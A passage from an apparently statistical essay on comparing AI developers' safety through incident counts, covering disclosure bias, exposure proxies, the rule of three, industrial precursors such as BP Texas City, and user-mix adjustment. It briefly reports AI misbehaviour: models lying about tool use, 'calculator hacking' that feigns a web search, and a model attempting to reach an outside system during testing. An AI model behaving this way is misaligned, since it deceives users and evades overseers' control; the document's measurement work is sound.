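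Voluntary disclosure is the biggest obstacle to comparing companies. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a quotation that establishes what happened.

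Despite this care, they warn that no count in the registry estimates a vendor's risk, because the counts depend on who publishes. Vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers who reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved harm.

A single prolific researcher can change the totals. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. One independent research site supplied 75 of them, none of which involved actual harm. If the site had concentrated on one company's products, that company would have gained dozens of records without hurting anybody. A company that invites researchers to report flaws might well be more careful than its rivals and still have the most records, just as the hospitals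 with better prevention recorded more clots.

The registry's duplicates can't reveal how many events never came to light because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, their sources overlap and aren't random samples. Ecologists use duplicates to estimate animal populations, and the method works when searches are independent. Suppose two independent searchers find 40 and 30 incidents, with 24 in common. The second has found 60% of the first one's incidents, so if it finds about 60% of all incidents, the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50. But if searchers all notice the same prominent incidents, this method would suggest that they had found nearly everything, even if they had missed many others.

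### Finding a denominator

Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be divided by exposure, and researchers have had to use proxies for that. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies report to California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, monthly incidents stayed almost flat while the rate per million miles fell. They interpret this as a sign that growth in driving, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

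Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles. Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars, or bookmarks, that users had given to eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, on the assumption that people gradually stop using old tools. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention. In simplified form, their model is

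$$\log(\text{expected incidents}) = \log(E) + a + b \times \text{search interest}$$

where $E$ is the weighted number of stars, and the data determine $a$ and $b$. Because $\log(E)$ has no coefficient of its own, doubling the stars doubles the expected incidents. The difference between actual and expected incidents is then a signal of excess risk. Raw counts surged in 2023, but this signal had already jumped in March 2022, and it stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data.

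The jump also appeared with half-lives of 6 and 12 months. But every version relied on stars, which don't show whether anyone used the tool, or how often. Adjusting for searches could also remove part of the real increase in fraud, if a wave of deepfake fraud leads people to search for the word.

Trout and colleagues needed a measure of usage for general-purpose AI as a whole. They calculated the 80% fall in incidents relative to usage from two indices, each an average of several data series, scaled so that 2023 equals 1 where the data allow.

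- The incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, figures that OpenAI publishes on harmful content, and figures from Anthropic on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material.
- The usage index combines the number of Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

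In 2025 the ratio of incidents to usage was 19.6% of its 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues recalculated it leaving out one series at a time, the result ranged from 11% to 31%. They also left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 versions. It rose sharply in the version that dropped both the database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own figures. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

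These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect a bias that most of the series share. If the true risk per use had stayed the same, $r$ would have had to fall by about 80% to produce the same ratio. That is plausible for news-based data. A newspaper that ran ten stories about chatbot errors in 2023 would not have run 190 in 2025, even if errors had grown nineteenfold along with use. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing. But lawsuits don't depend on an editor's interest, and they grew only about threefold, which makes at least some real improvement more likely.

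Trout and colleagues admit that their incident index is weaker than their usage index, because it mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped. A company that hires more moderators and bans more accounts raises the incident index, even if its product becomes safer. Part of the usage index's growth may not reflect more use, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question. And three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically.

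An industry-wide ratio also can't supply $E$ for a particular developer. Only one of the paper's comparisons takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. That is a much smaller fall than the headline figure would suggest, though it covers a single year and better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

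Better figures would have to come from the developers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company running a system often has the most complete data on exposure and failures, but may also have an interest in the result. It could choose the unit of exposure after seeing the incident count. Anthropic's first search found one incident per 47,000 test runs, while its largest found one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate sounds far more reassuring, but only about 2% of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so most of them probably could not have involved this kind of incident. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing their unit of exposure before they search.

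## How much does a period without incidents prove?

Suppose a developer chooses its unit of exposure in advance, searches its logs thoroughly and finds no incidents. Its true incident rate could still be well above zero, because luck can produce the same logs as careful work.

### The rule of three

If a developer's true rate is $\lambda$ incidents per session ($h \times \theta$ in the main formula), it should expect $\lambda E$ incidents in $E$ sessions. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none is

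$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda E}$$

A clean record is usually taken to rule out any incident rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For an exposure $E$, the borderline rate $\lambda$ satisfies $e^{-\lambda E} = 0.05$, so $\lambda E = \ln 20 \approx 3$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about $3/E$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

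Developer A has 40 million sessions a year, so a year without incidents would give a limit of 3/40, or 0.075 incidents per million sessions. That still allows three incidents a year. A year without ordinary incidents would nevertheless be remarkable, because an average developer with A's case mix would have had 40.

The limit also assumes that A records every incident. If A records only 60% of them, the limit rises to 3 / (40 × 0.6) = 0.125 per million. The evidence is also weaker if incidents share a cause. If each fault causes three incidents, a clean year rules out a rate above three faults, or nine incidents, a year, so the limit is 9 / 40 = 0.225 per million.

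Treating an upper limit as an estimate leads to errors. If Developer B had no incidents in 20 million sessions, its limit would be 0.15 per million, twice A's, only because it had fewer sessions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this kind of comparison, and for compounding pessimism when people combine several risks. If A had no incidents in any of ten categories, adding up the ten limits of 0.075 would give 0.75 per million, but applying the rule once to the combined record would give 0.075.

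*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious limits can lead to poor decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. For an AI developer, that information includes other developers' incident rates. A later section explains how to combine a short record with the group average.

### Rare and severe incidents

Most people worry more about severe incidents than ordinary ones, and a developer might have a severe one only once in several years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average developer has 0.5 severe incidents a year and a careful one has 0.25. The average developer has a 61% chance of a year without a severe incident ($e^{-0.5}$), and the careful one has a 78% chance ($e^{-0.25}$).

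Now take a developer that is equally likely to be either kind. After one clean year, the probability that it is the careful kind is

$$\frac{0.78}{0.78 + 0.61} = 0.56$$

The incident-free year raised the probability from 50% to 56%. A single severe incident would have lowered it only to 39%, so one bad year is also weak evidence.

More clean years help, but slowly:

| Clean years in a row | Probability that the developer is careful | Chance that a careful developer gets this record |
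|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 78% |
| 2 | 62% | 61% |
| 5 | 78% | 29% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% |
| 12 | 95% | 5% |

It takes 12 years without a severe incident to be 95% sure that a developer is at least twice as safe as average. Only one in 20 developers that are twice as safe as average would go that long without one.

### Picking out a clean record afterwards

People usually notice a clean record after it has happened, which makes it even weaker evidence. Imagine five developers that are equally risky, each with 0.5 severe incidents a year. Any one of them has a 37% chance of a clean two-year record ($e^{-1}$). The chance that at least one of them has such a record is

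$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^5 \approx 0.90$$

Among twelve such developers, four or five would be expected to have clean records by chance, so there will nearly always be one that seems to have done something right. If a journalist asks that developer to explain its record, it will probably offer a reason.

A developer can also choose which period to report. If it counts from the day after its last severe incident, it will always have a clean record of some length. At 0.5 incidents a year, the average gap between incidents is two years. The 37% figure applies only if somebody chooses the developer and the dates before the period begins.

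### How much testing would be enough?

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the paper came out.

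Even that is a best case, because a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers, allowing for some deaths. If their true death rate was 20% lower, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If it was 5% lower, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

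Common events are much easier to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to match the human injury rate. (Fleets have since driven far enough for researchers to measure crash rates directly, as a later section describes.)

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If an average developer had one severe incident per 100 million sessions, another developer would need 300 million sessions without one to show that it was no worse. It would need about 12 billion sessions to have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% better. Developer A, with 40 million sessions a year, would take about 300 years to reach 12 billion.

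Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what one can infer from a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

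After one clean year, this observer therefore puts the chance of another at 1/2, and after four clean years at 4/5. Critical systems in civil aircraft often have to meet a standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion such hours, which would take a single copy of the system about 114,000 years.

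AI developers run many copies of a model at once, which shortens the wait. But they also keep replacing their models, and an old model's record may not apply to a new one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered this problem. If a development method has succeeded all $n$ times it was used, and the observer again began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A developer that has released six models without a severe incident would therefore have a 1/8 chance of one with the seventh.

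They thought such figures were probably optimistic, because the formula treats each new product as similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The assumption looks especially doubtful for AI, since a more capable model may be able to cause harm that its predecessors couldn't.

An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that when the goal is far beyond what testing can cover, nearly all of that confidence has to come from those reasons rather than the test. For example, after testing a program for a thousand hours, someone can give it even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed in those odds before the test. Littlewood and Strigini were also sceptical of the usual reasons, such as a company's good development process,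 because few companies had statistics to support them.

### Can minor events stand in for disasters?

Minor events are an attractive substitute because they are common. If a developer expects 300 a year, the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 17, so a fall to 150 would be obvious within a year. But the risk of a disaster may not have fallen too.

The best-known argument for a link between minor and serious incidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives his ratio as one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. According to *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*, many industries still use his theory that preventing minor incidents also prevents serious ones, although some researchers dispute it.

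BP's refinery in Texas City is a counterexample. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. On 17 March 2005 the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever. Six days later, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

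The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concluded that the low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of such a disaster. An injury rate mostly measures individual accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing. BP's rate also counted a death the same as any other injury, so it could improve in 2004 even though three workers died at the refinery that year.

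Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig hired from Transocean. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate its low injury rate, when the well blew out and killed 11 people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP's safety indicators for the Gulf in 2009 included injuries and oil spills but not well kicks, unexpected flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout.

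These two cases also have a selection problem, because investigators study the sites that exploded. Many sites with low injury rates never have a disaster, and sites with high rates may have more disasters. The cases show that a disaster can happen at a site with a low injury rate, but we need data from many companies to learn whether a low rate makes one less likely.

Studies of workplace injuries disagree about whether injury rates predict deaths. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) worked with ten construction companies and analysed 17 years of injury records. They found that the injuries were almost entirely random and that injury rates had no discernible association with deaths. But SHP's *Safety Metrics*, a trade press article, cites research on American mines as strong evidence that ordinary injury figures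 predict later fatal events. Both findings could be right, since people die in different ways in mining and construction. A real link is also hard to detect when deaths are rare and injury counts are noisy. In an example from Hallowell and colleagues, one company has an injury rate of 1.4 (95% interval 0.7 to 3.0) and another has a rate of 0.8 (0.5 to 1.2), so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

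A better reply to the counterexamples is that BP was counting the wrong minor events. A useful precursor is an event that would have become the disaster if one or two more things had gone wrong. Texas City had many such events. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while managers were celebrating the injury rate. The vent stack that caused the explosion had released flammable material eight times before, and BP had investigated only two of the releases as safety incidents.

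The Deepwater Horizon blowout also had a precursor. A little over a month earlier, the rig's crew was slow to respond to a well kick. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes a similar delay on another Transocean rig four months before the disaster, when mud and gas or oil reached the rig floor but didn't ignite. The board's investigators argued that better indicators might have revealed many of the underlying problems in time.

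That is plausible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight. Nobody reports how many refineries had a similar rise in leaks and no explosion. The number of precursors is also only half of what one needs to know:

$$\text{disasters per year} = \text{precursors per year} \times \text{chance that a precursor becomes a disaster}$$

In a hypothetical example, a rig has 20 kicks a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming a blowout, so the expected number of blowouts is 0.2 a year. If the number of kicks halved but the crew responded so slowly that the chance tripled, the expected number would rise to 0.3. The rig would be more dangerous despite having fewer kicks. The Chemical Safety Board sensibly lists response time to kicks as an indicator, along with the number of kicks.

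Wrong answers from a chatbot are like cuts and falls in a workplace. They can harm people, but they are little evidence of whether a model could break out of a test environment. More relevant evidence would be a model's attempt to reach an outside system during a test, and how long staff took to notice and stop it.

Precursor counts depend heavily on the share of events that gets recorded, because a near miss leaves no injury that someone would have to explain. Of the eight earlier releases at Texas City, three never entered any BP database. Automatic records are less vulnerable to underreporting. The refinery's computers had stored the tower's liquid level during every restart for five years, and in more than three-quarters of those restarts the level had risen above the gauge's range. Managers could have learned this from the records without any worker reporting it, but they hadn't checked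 them.

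## How do easier users and settings make a developer look safer?

A developer whose customers mostly ask for recipes will have fewer incidents per session than one whose customers run software agents on company servers, even if both developers are equally careful. More data narrows the margin of error around each incident rate, but it doesn't correct for this difference in users.

### The safer company can have the worse rate

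In a new invented example, Developers A and B each have 40 million sessions and record all their incidents. Half of A's sessions are high-risk, such as those in which an agent works with a customer's files, compared with one in 20 of B's.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk sessions | 20 million | 38 million |
| High-risk sessions | 20 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million low-risk sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
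| Incidents per million high-risk sessions | 8 | 10 |
| Total incidents | 170 | 58 |
| Raw rate per million sessions | 4.25 | 1.45 |
| Rate standardised to the pooled mix | 2.56 | 3.48 |

A's raw rate is almost three times B's, although A is safer in both settings. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Standardisation compares the companies as if both had the same mix of sessions. Together they had 58 million low-risk sessions and 22 million high-risk ones, or 72.5% and 27.5%. With that mix, A's rate would be 26% lower than B's: 0.725 × 0.5 + 0.275 × 8 = 2.56 per million for A, and 0.725 × 1 + 0.275 × 10 = 3.48 per million for B.

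A different mix would change the size of the gap. A's rate would be half of B's with only low-risk sessions and 80% of B's with only high-risk ones. A has the lower rate with any mix because it does better in both settings. If A had done better in one setting and worse in the other, the ranking would have depended on the choice of mix, and publishing separate results for the two settings would be more honest.

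Standardising also makes the comparison less precise. If an analyst had to estimate these rates from one year's counts, B's high-risk rate would rest on only 20 incidents. The standardised gap of 0.91 would have a standard error of 0.66, so it could easily be due to chance. The raw gap of 2.80 would have a standard error of only 0.38, so the analyst would have much stronger evidence for the wrong ranking than for the right one.

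The developer effect θ corrects for mix slightly differently, by comparing each company's incidents with the number an average developer would have had with the same sessions. If an average developer had 0.75 incidents per million low-risk sessions and 9 per million high-risk ones, it would have had 195 incidents with A's sessions and 46.5 with B's. A's θ is then 170 / 195 = 0.87, and B's is 58 / 46.5 = 1.25.

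### How large is the error?

Economists call this kind of error omitted-variable bias. It equals the effect of the missing factor multiplied by the difference between the developers in that factor:

$$\text{bias} = \gamma \times (\bar{Z}_A - \bar{Z}_B)$$

Here $\gamma$ is how many more incidents per million high-risk sessions have than low-risk ones, and $\bar{Z}_A$ and $\bar{Z}_B$ are the shares of high-risk sessions at A and B. $\gamma$ is 7.5 at A and 9 at B, or 8.25 on average. The shares differ by 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the bias is 8.25 × 0.45 = 3.71. Adding that to the standardised difference of −0.91 gives the raw difference of 2.80.

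A factor biases a comparison between developers only if it affects how often incidents happen and also differs between the developers. For example, two companies' users may differ a lot in the languages they use, but this doesn't bias the comparison if incidents are equally common in every language.

Adjusting for one factor can also remove part of the bias from another. If companies use agents more than individuals do, adjusting for the type of customer also removes some of the difference in agent use, and only the remaining difference causes bias.

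### What sorting did to estimates of teachers

In *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*, Rothstein (2009) measured how much sorting bias remains after different adjustments. He used reading scores from about 49,000 North Carolina fifth graders and compared teachers within the same school.

He first assumed that principals assign pupils to teachers using only facts that researchers can also see, including earlier reading and mathematics scores, parents' education, learning disabilities and hours of television. Under that assumption, a model that adjusts for all of these facts is correct, and a simpler model's error is the difference between its estimates and the full model's. The teachers' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.096, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

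| What the simpler model adjusts for | Standard deviation of the error | Variance of the error, relative to true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.171 | 318% |
| Last year's score, by subtracting it | 0.070 | 53% |
| Last year's score, with a weight estimated from the data | 0.035 | 13% |
| Three earlier reading scores | 0.018 | 3% |

The errors are larger than the variance percentages make them look. An error variance of 13% means the typical error is more than a third of the typical difference between teachers.

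Subtracting last year's score works poorly because unusual gains tend to reverse. A pupil whose gain in fourth grade was one standard deviation above average will typically have a gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average in fifth, which makes the new teacher look worse under the simple model. The same could happen with AI customers. A firm may change developers after an unlucky run of incidents, and the new developer would then get credit when the firm's incident rate returns to normal.

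Principals also know things about pupils that aren't in any dataset. To estimate how much this matters, Rothstein supposed that a principal uses everything she knows to predict each pupil's progress, then assigns classes partly by that prediction. Researchers can see only the part of the prediction that comes from test scores, but they can measure how much it differs between classes. If the hidden part affects assignments in the same way, they can calculate the resulting error.

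The answer depends heavily on what the principal knows. Even the model with three earlier scores could have an error of almost any size:

- If the principal predicts true progress from nothing but pupils' true past achievement, the error has a standard deviation of 0.004.
- If she also has other information that is just as useful, such as knowledge of the family, it rises to 0.051.
- If she has that information but predicts gains on the test itself, which partly reflect luck in last year's score, it rises to 0.076.

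The teachers' estimated effects in that model had a standard deviation of 0.100, so the error could be trivial or three-quarters as large as the differences between teachers that it distorts. It is impossible to tell which from the test scores, because the cases differ in what the principal knows.

Chetty and colleagues later tested one group of hidden factors by linking pupils to their parents' tax records. Leaving out family income and similar facts biased their predictions of teachers' effects by at most 0.3%, while leaving out earlier scores biased them by more than 40%. That is reassuring about income, but a tax return doesn't contain everything a principal knows about a child. (A later section describes their more general test, which uses changes of staff.)

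Comparisons of AI developers by their public incident counts adjust for nothing, like the top row of the table. Hidden sorting may also be a bigger problem here. A developer's sales staff know which customers have their own review teams, and customers know which of their tasks are dangerous, but no public dataset contains either fact.

### Do developers really have different users?

The two companies that publish the most about their users appear to have quite different users. According to Gizmodo, work accounted for about 47% of ChatGPT use on individual accounts in June 2024 and 27% a year later. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share kept falling until December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found no break in the trend the following quarter.

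Personal use and coursework made up 54% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in February 2026. On ChatGPT, 73% of messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. The comparison is rough because the units and dates differ.

A company's mix can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. PPC Land links the growth in personal use partly to a Super Bowl advertising campaign, which brought in many first-time users. School holidays also contributed, since coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break and by 5 points elsewhere. A company's hazard could therefore change noticeably within three months even if its safety work stayed the same.

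Coding agents probably create larger differences than personal use does, because an agent that works alone has more time to do damage before anyone notices. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Its coding agent, Claude Code, scored 0.37 points higher on average than its chat service and Cowork, its agent for other long tasks. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

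OpenAI also has a coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and business accounts, and warns that its figures probably understate business and technical use. An analyst who compared the two companies' published breakdowns of use would miss many of the sessions that matter most.

Users' languages and requests also vary by region. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, which would raise the hazard if safeguards work less well in those languages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages worldwide concern images and other media, but more than 10% do in Brazil and Colombia. Image tools carry some risks of their own, such as deepfakes.

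Much less is known about minors and people in distress, who may be the most vulnerable users. OpenAI (2026) excludes anyone with a declared age under 18 from its usage data, so those data can't show whether ChatGPT has more young users than its competitors. The nearest figure for distress is in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, which reports that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the total at about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% would be nearly 50 million messages a day. Most of these probably don't come from people in crisis, and the category would probably miss someone in crisis who asked only about the dose of a medicine.

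These studies measure how often people use AI for different purposes, which gives a rough estimate of $\bar{Z}_A - \bar{Z}_B$ in the bias formula. They don't measure how often each purpose leads to an incident, so they give no estimate of $\gamma$.

There is some indirect evidence that the mix of users and settings matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as lying about tool use. For many of them, the rate changed more while a single model was in use than when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. Shifts in what users ask could explain this, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

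### The hardest cases may go to the best developer

Sorting can make a good performer look worse, as well as make a poor one look better. Rothstein notes that a principal may send struggling readers to the best reading teacher, or give an easy class to a favourite. Neither practice clearly dominated in his data. The correlation between a teacher's true effect and the error in estimating it was between −0.09 and 0.14, depending on the model.

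With AI, difficult work tends to go to capable models. Anthropic found that 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Work conversations also involved about twice as much text when the tasks came from the best-paid third of occupations as when they came from the worst-paid third. If the developer of the most capable model is also the most careful, as A is in the example, its raw rate will understate how careful it is.

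Attackers have a similar reason to choose a capable model. Someone trying to break into a bank wants the best help available. A popular product is also an attractive target, since a trick that works on it reaches more victims. But a criminal may prefer a weaker model that doesn't refuse, which would send the dangerous users to careless developers. None of the usage studies counts attackers by developer, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

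Even a small difference in the share of attackers could change which developer looks safer. Suppose attackers account for 1% of B's high-risk sessions and 0.5% of A's, and their sessions cause 500 more incidents per million than other high-risk sessions. The difference in attackers would add 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 incidents per million to B's rate relative to A's. B's high-risk rate is only 2 per million higher than A's, so it would be 0.5 per million lower if both developers had the same high-risk users.

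### What could replace last year's test score?

In Rothstein's data, the previous year's score explained 63.5% of the variation in fifth-grade reading scores within schools. Adding five more test scores raised this to 69.3%. Another 28 facts about the pupils and their families raised it only to 69.6%.

The obvious facts about AI customers, such as their industry, size and country, resemble those 28 facts. They are useful when nothing better is available, but they are probably a poor substitute for directly measuring how risky a customer's requests are.

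Even if developers published each customer's past incidents, these would be too rare to help. At 2 incidents per million sessions, a customer with 10,000 sessions a year would average one incident every 50 years, so nearly every customer would have the same score of zero.

A better measure would use failures that happen more often. One could take a random sample of each developer's requests, give them all to one reference model, and have the same grader count the bad responses. The share of bad responses would be a risk score for that developer's requests. Because every request would go to the same model, differences in the score would come from the requests.

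With invented numbers, suppose the reference model responds badly to 20 in 100,000 low-risk requests and 200 in 100,000 high-risk ones. A's mix would score 110 per 100,000 and B's would score 29, so A's requests are 3.8 times as risky. If incidents rise in proportion to the score, and both companies record the same share of incidents, then

$$\frac{\theta_A}{\theta_B} = \frac{4.25 / 110}{1.45 / 29} = 0.77$$

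A's incident rate is 23% lower than B's after the adjustment, which is close to the 26% from standardisation. Using the score avoids having to sort sessions into low-risk and high-risk first.

To predict how often a new version of ChatGPT would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues kept the users' requests the same and changed the model. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded that reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

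The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replaying requests therefore looks promising for ordinary chat if the setup is realistic.

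Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This is impressive, but few outside customers would grant the access it required.

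### Privacy and validity

Privacy is the first obstacle to a risk score. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) say that AI companies usually can't share users' conversations with outsiders. The researchers instead gave 15 models from four companies 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication.

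Giving every model the same requests standardises the comparison, but it can't measure how risky each company's own users are. The WildChat conversations are also old and mostly short. When Sheahan and Carroll used them to predict misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in real use, the errors were about 37 times as large for problems linked to agents as for other problems.

A risk score would need recent requests from each developer, but they wouldn't have to leave the developer's servers. If anyone could download the reference model, each developer could run the same version itself and publish only the totals. An outside auditor would have to check the sampling, since a developer could improve its θ by submitting its riskiest requests.

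Developers can give outsiders this kind of access. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude usage through a tool designed to protect privacy, and then audited the data they received. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists them as METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford.

Protecting privacy can still distort the score. OpenAI adds random noise to its published usage statistics so that nobody can use them to identify an individual. The noise barely affects the share of messages about work, but it could obscure a count as small as 29 bad responses.

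The need for users' consent is a bigger problem. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and their main study left out business customers and Codex. If A's and B's high-risk sessions all came from excluded accounts, both companies would score 20 per 100,000. The adjustment would then have no effect, and A would again look almost three times as dangerous as B.

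The score could also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy:

- The reference model has its own weaknesses, so requests that are risky for it may be safe for another model. Repeating the exercise with several reference models would show whether the result depends on the choice.
- A weak reference model may fail harmlessly at a request that a stronger one could carry out. It would then underestimate the risk from attackers, so it needs to be about as capable as the models under comparison.
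- The text of a request doesn't reveal who sent it or what they did with the answer. A question about lethal doses may come from a nurse or from someone in danger.
- Later messages in a conversation depend on the developer's own earlier replies. If a developer's model calms a dangerous conversation, the later messages will look easy and the score will remove credit that the developer earned, which is the over-adjustment problem again. Using only opening messages avoids this but misses risks that build up over a long conversation.

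### Estimating the adjustment within each developer

The risk-score calculation assumed that incidents rise in proportion to the score. An analyst should estimate that relationship from real incidents, and the estimate will depend on which sessions the analyst compares.

In the main example, suppose an analyst knows only each company's overall rate and its share of high-risk sessions. A has 2.80 more incidents per million than B, and its share of high-risk sessions is 0.45 higher, so high-risk sessions seem to add 2.80 / 0.45 = 6.2 incidents per million. Adjusting with that figure makes A and B look equally safe, because it attributes the whole gap to their users and hides the effect of A's better practices.

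Pooling all the sessions regardless of company is better but still wrong. High-risk sessions then seem to add 7.35 incidents per million, and A's advantage comes out as 0.51 instead of 0.91. Most of the high-risk sessions are A's, and A handles them more safely than B would, so pooling understates how dangerous they are.

Comparing sessions within each company avoids this error because the developer stays the same. The difference is 7.5 at A and 9 at B, and the average of 8.25 gives the correct advantage of 0.91.

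For teachers, the choice makes little practical difference. When Chetty and colleagues stopped restricting the comparison to pupils of the same teacher, their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals. They attribute this to most of the variation in pupils' characteristics being within classrooms. AI developers may be more specialised than teachers, which would make the choice matter more.

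We can't learn how much riskier banks are than other customers from a company that serves only banks. Chetty and colleagues point out a similar limit in schools, where researchers can separate a school's effect from its teachers' effects only if some teachers have worked in more than one school. For AI, the equivalent would be customers who have used more than one developer.

The sessions should also come from the same period. If a company tightened its safeguards the same month it began serving hospitals, comparing earlier and later sessions would make hospitals look like a safer setting than they are.

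## How can a placebo test expose credit that was not earned?

After adjusting for users and settings, an analyst can use a placebo test to check whether the adjustment worked. An incomplete adjustment and a real developer effect both look like a difference in incident rates between companies, so the rates alone can't distinguish them. The test runs the same analysis on an outcome that the developer cannot have affected, so the true effect is zero. If the analysis still finds an effect, something other than the developer produced it, and the same thing may have produced part of the apparent effect on incidents.

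### Can next year's teacher change last year's score?

A teacher can't affect what pupils learned before joining the class. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), Rothstein used this to test three common kinds of value-added model on data from North Carolina pupils. In a simplified version of these models, $A_4$ and $A_5$ are a pupil's scores at the end of fourth and fifth grade, $\mu_j$ is the fifth-grade teacher's contribution, and $e$ is everything else.

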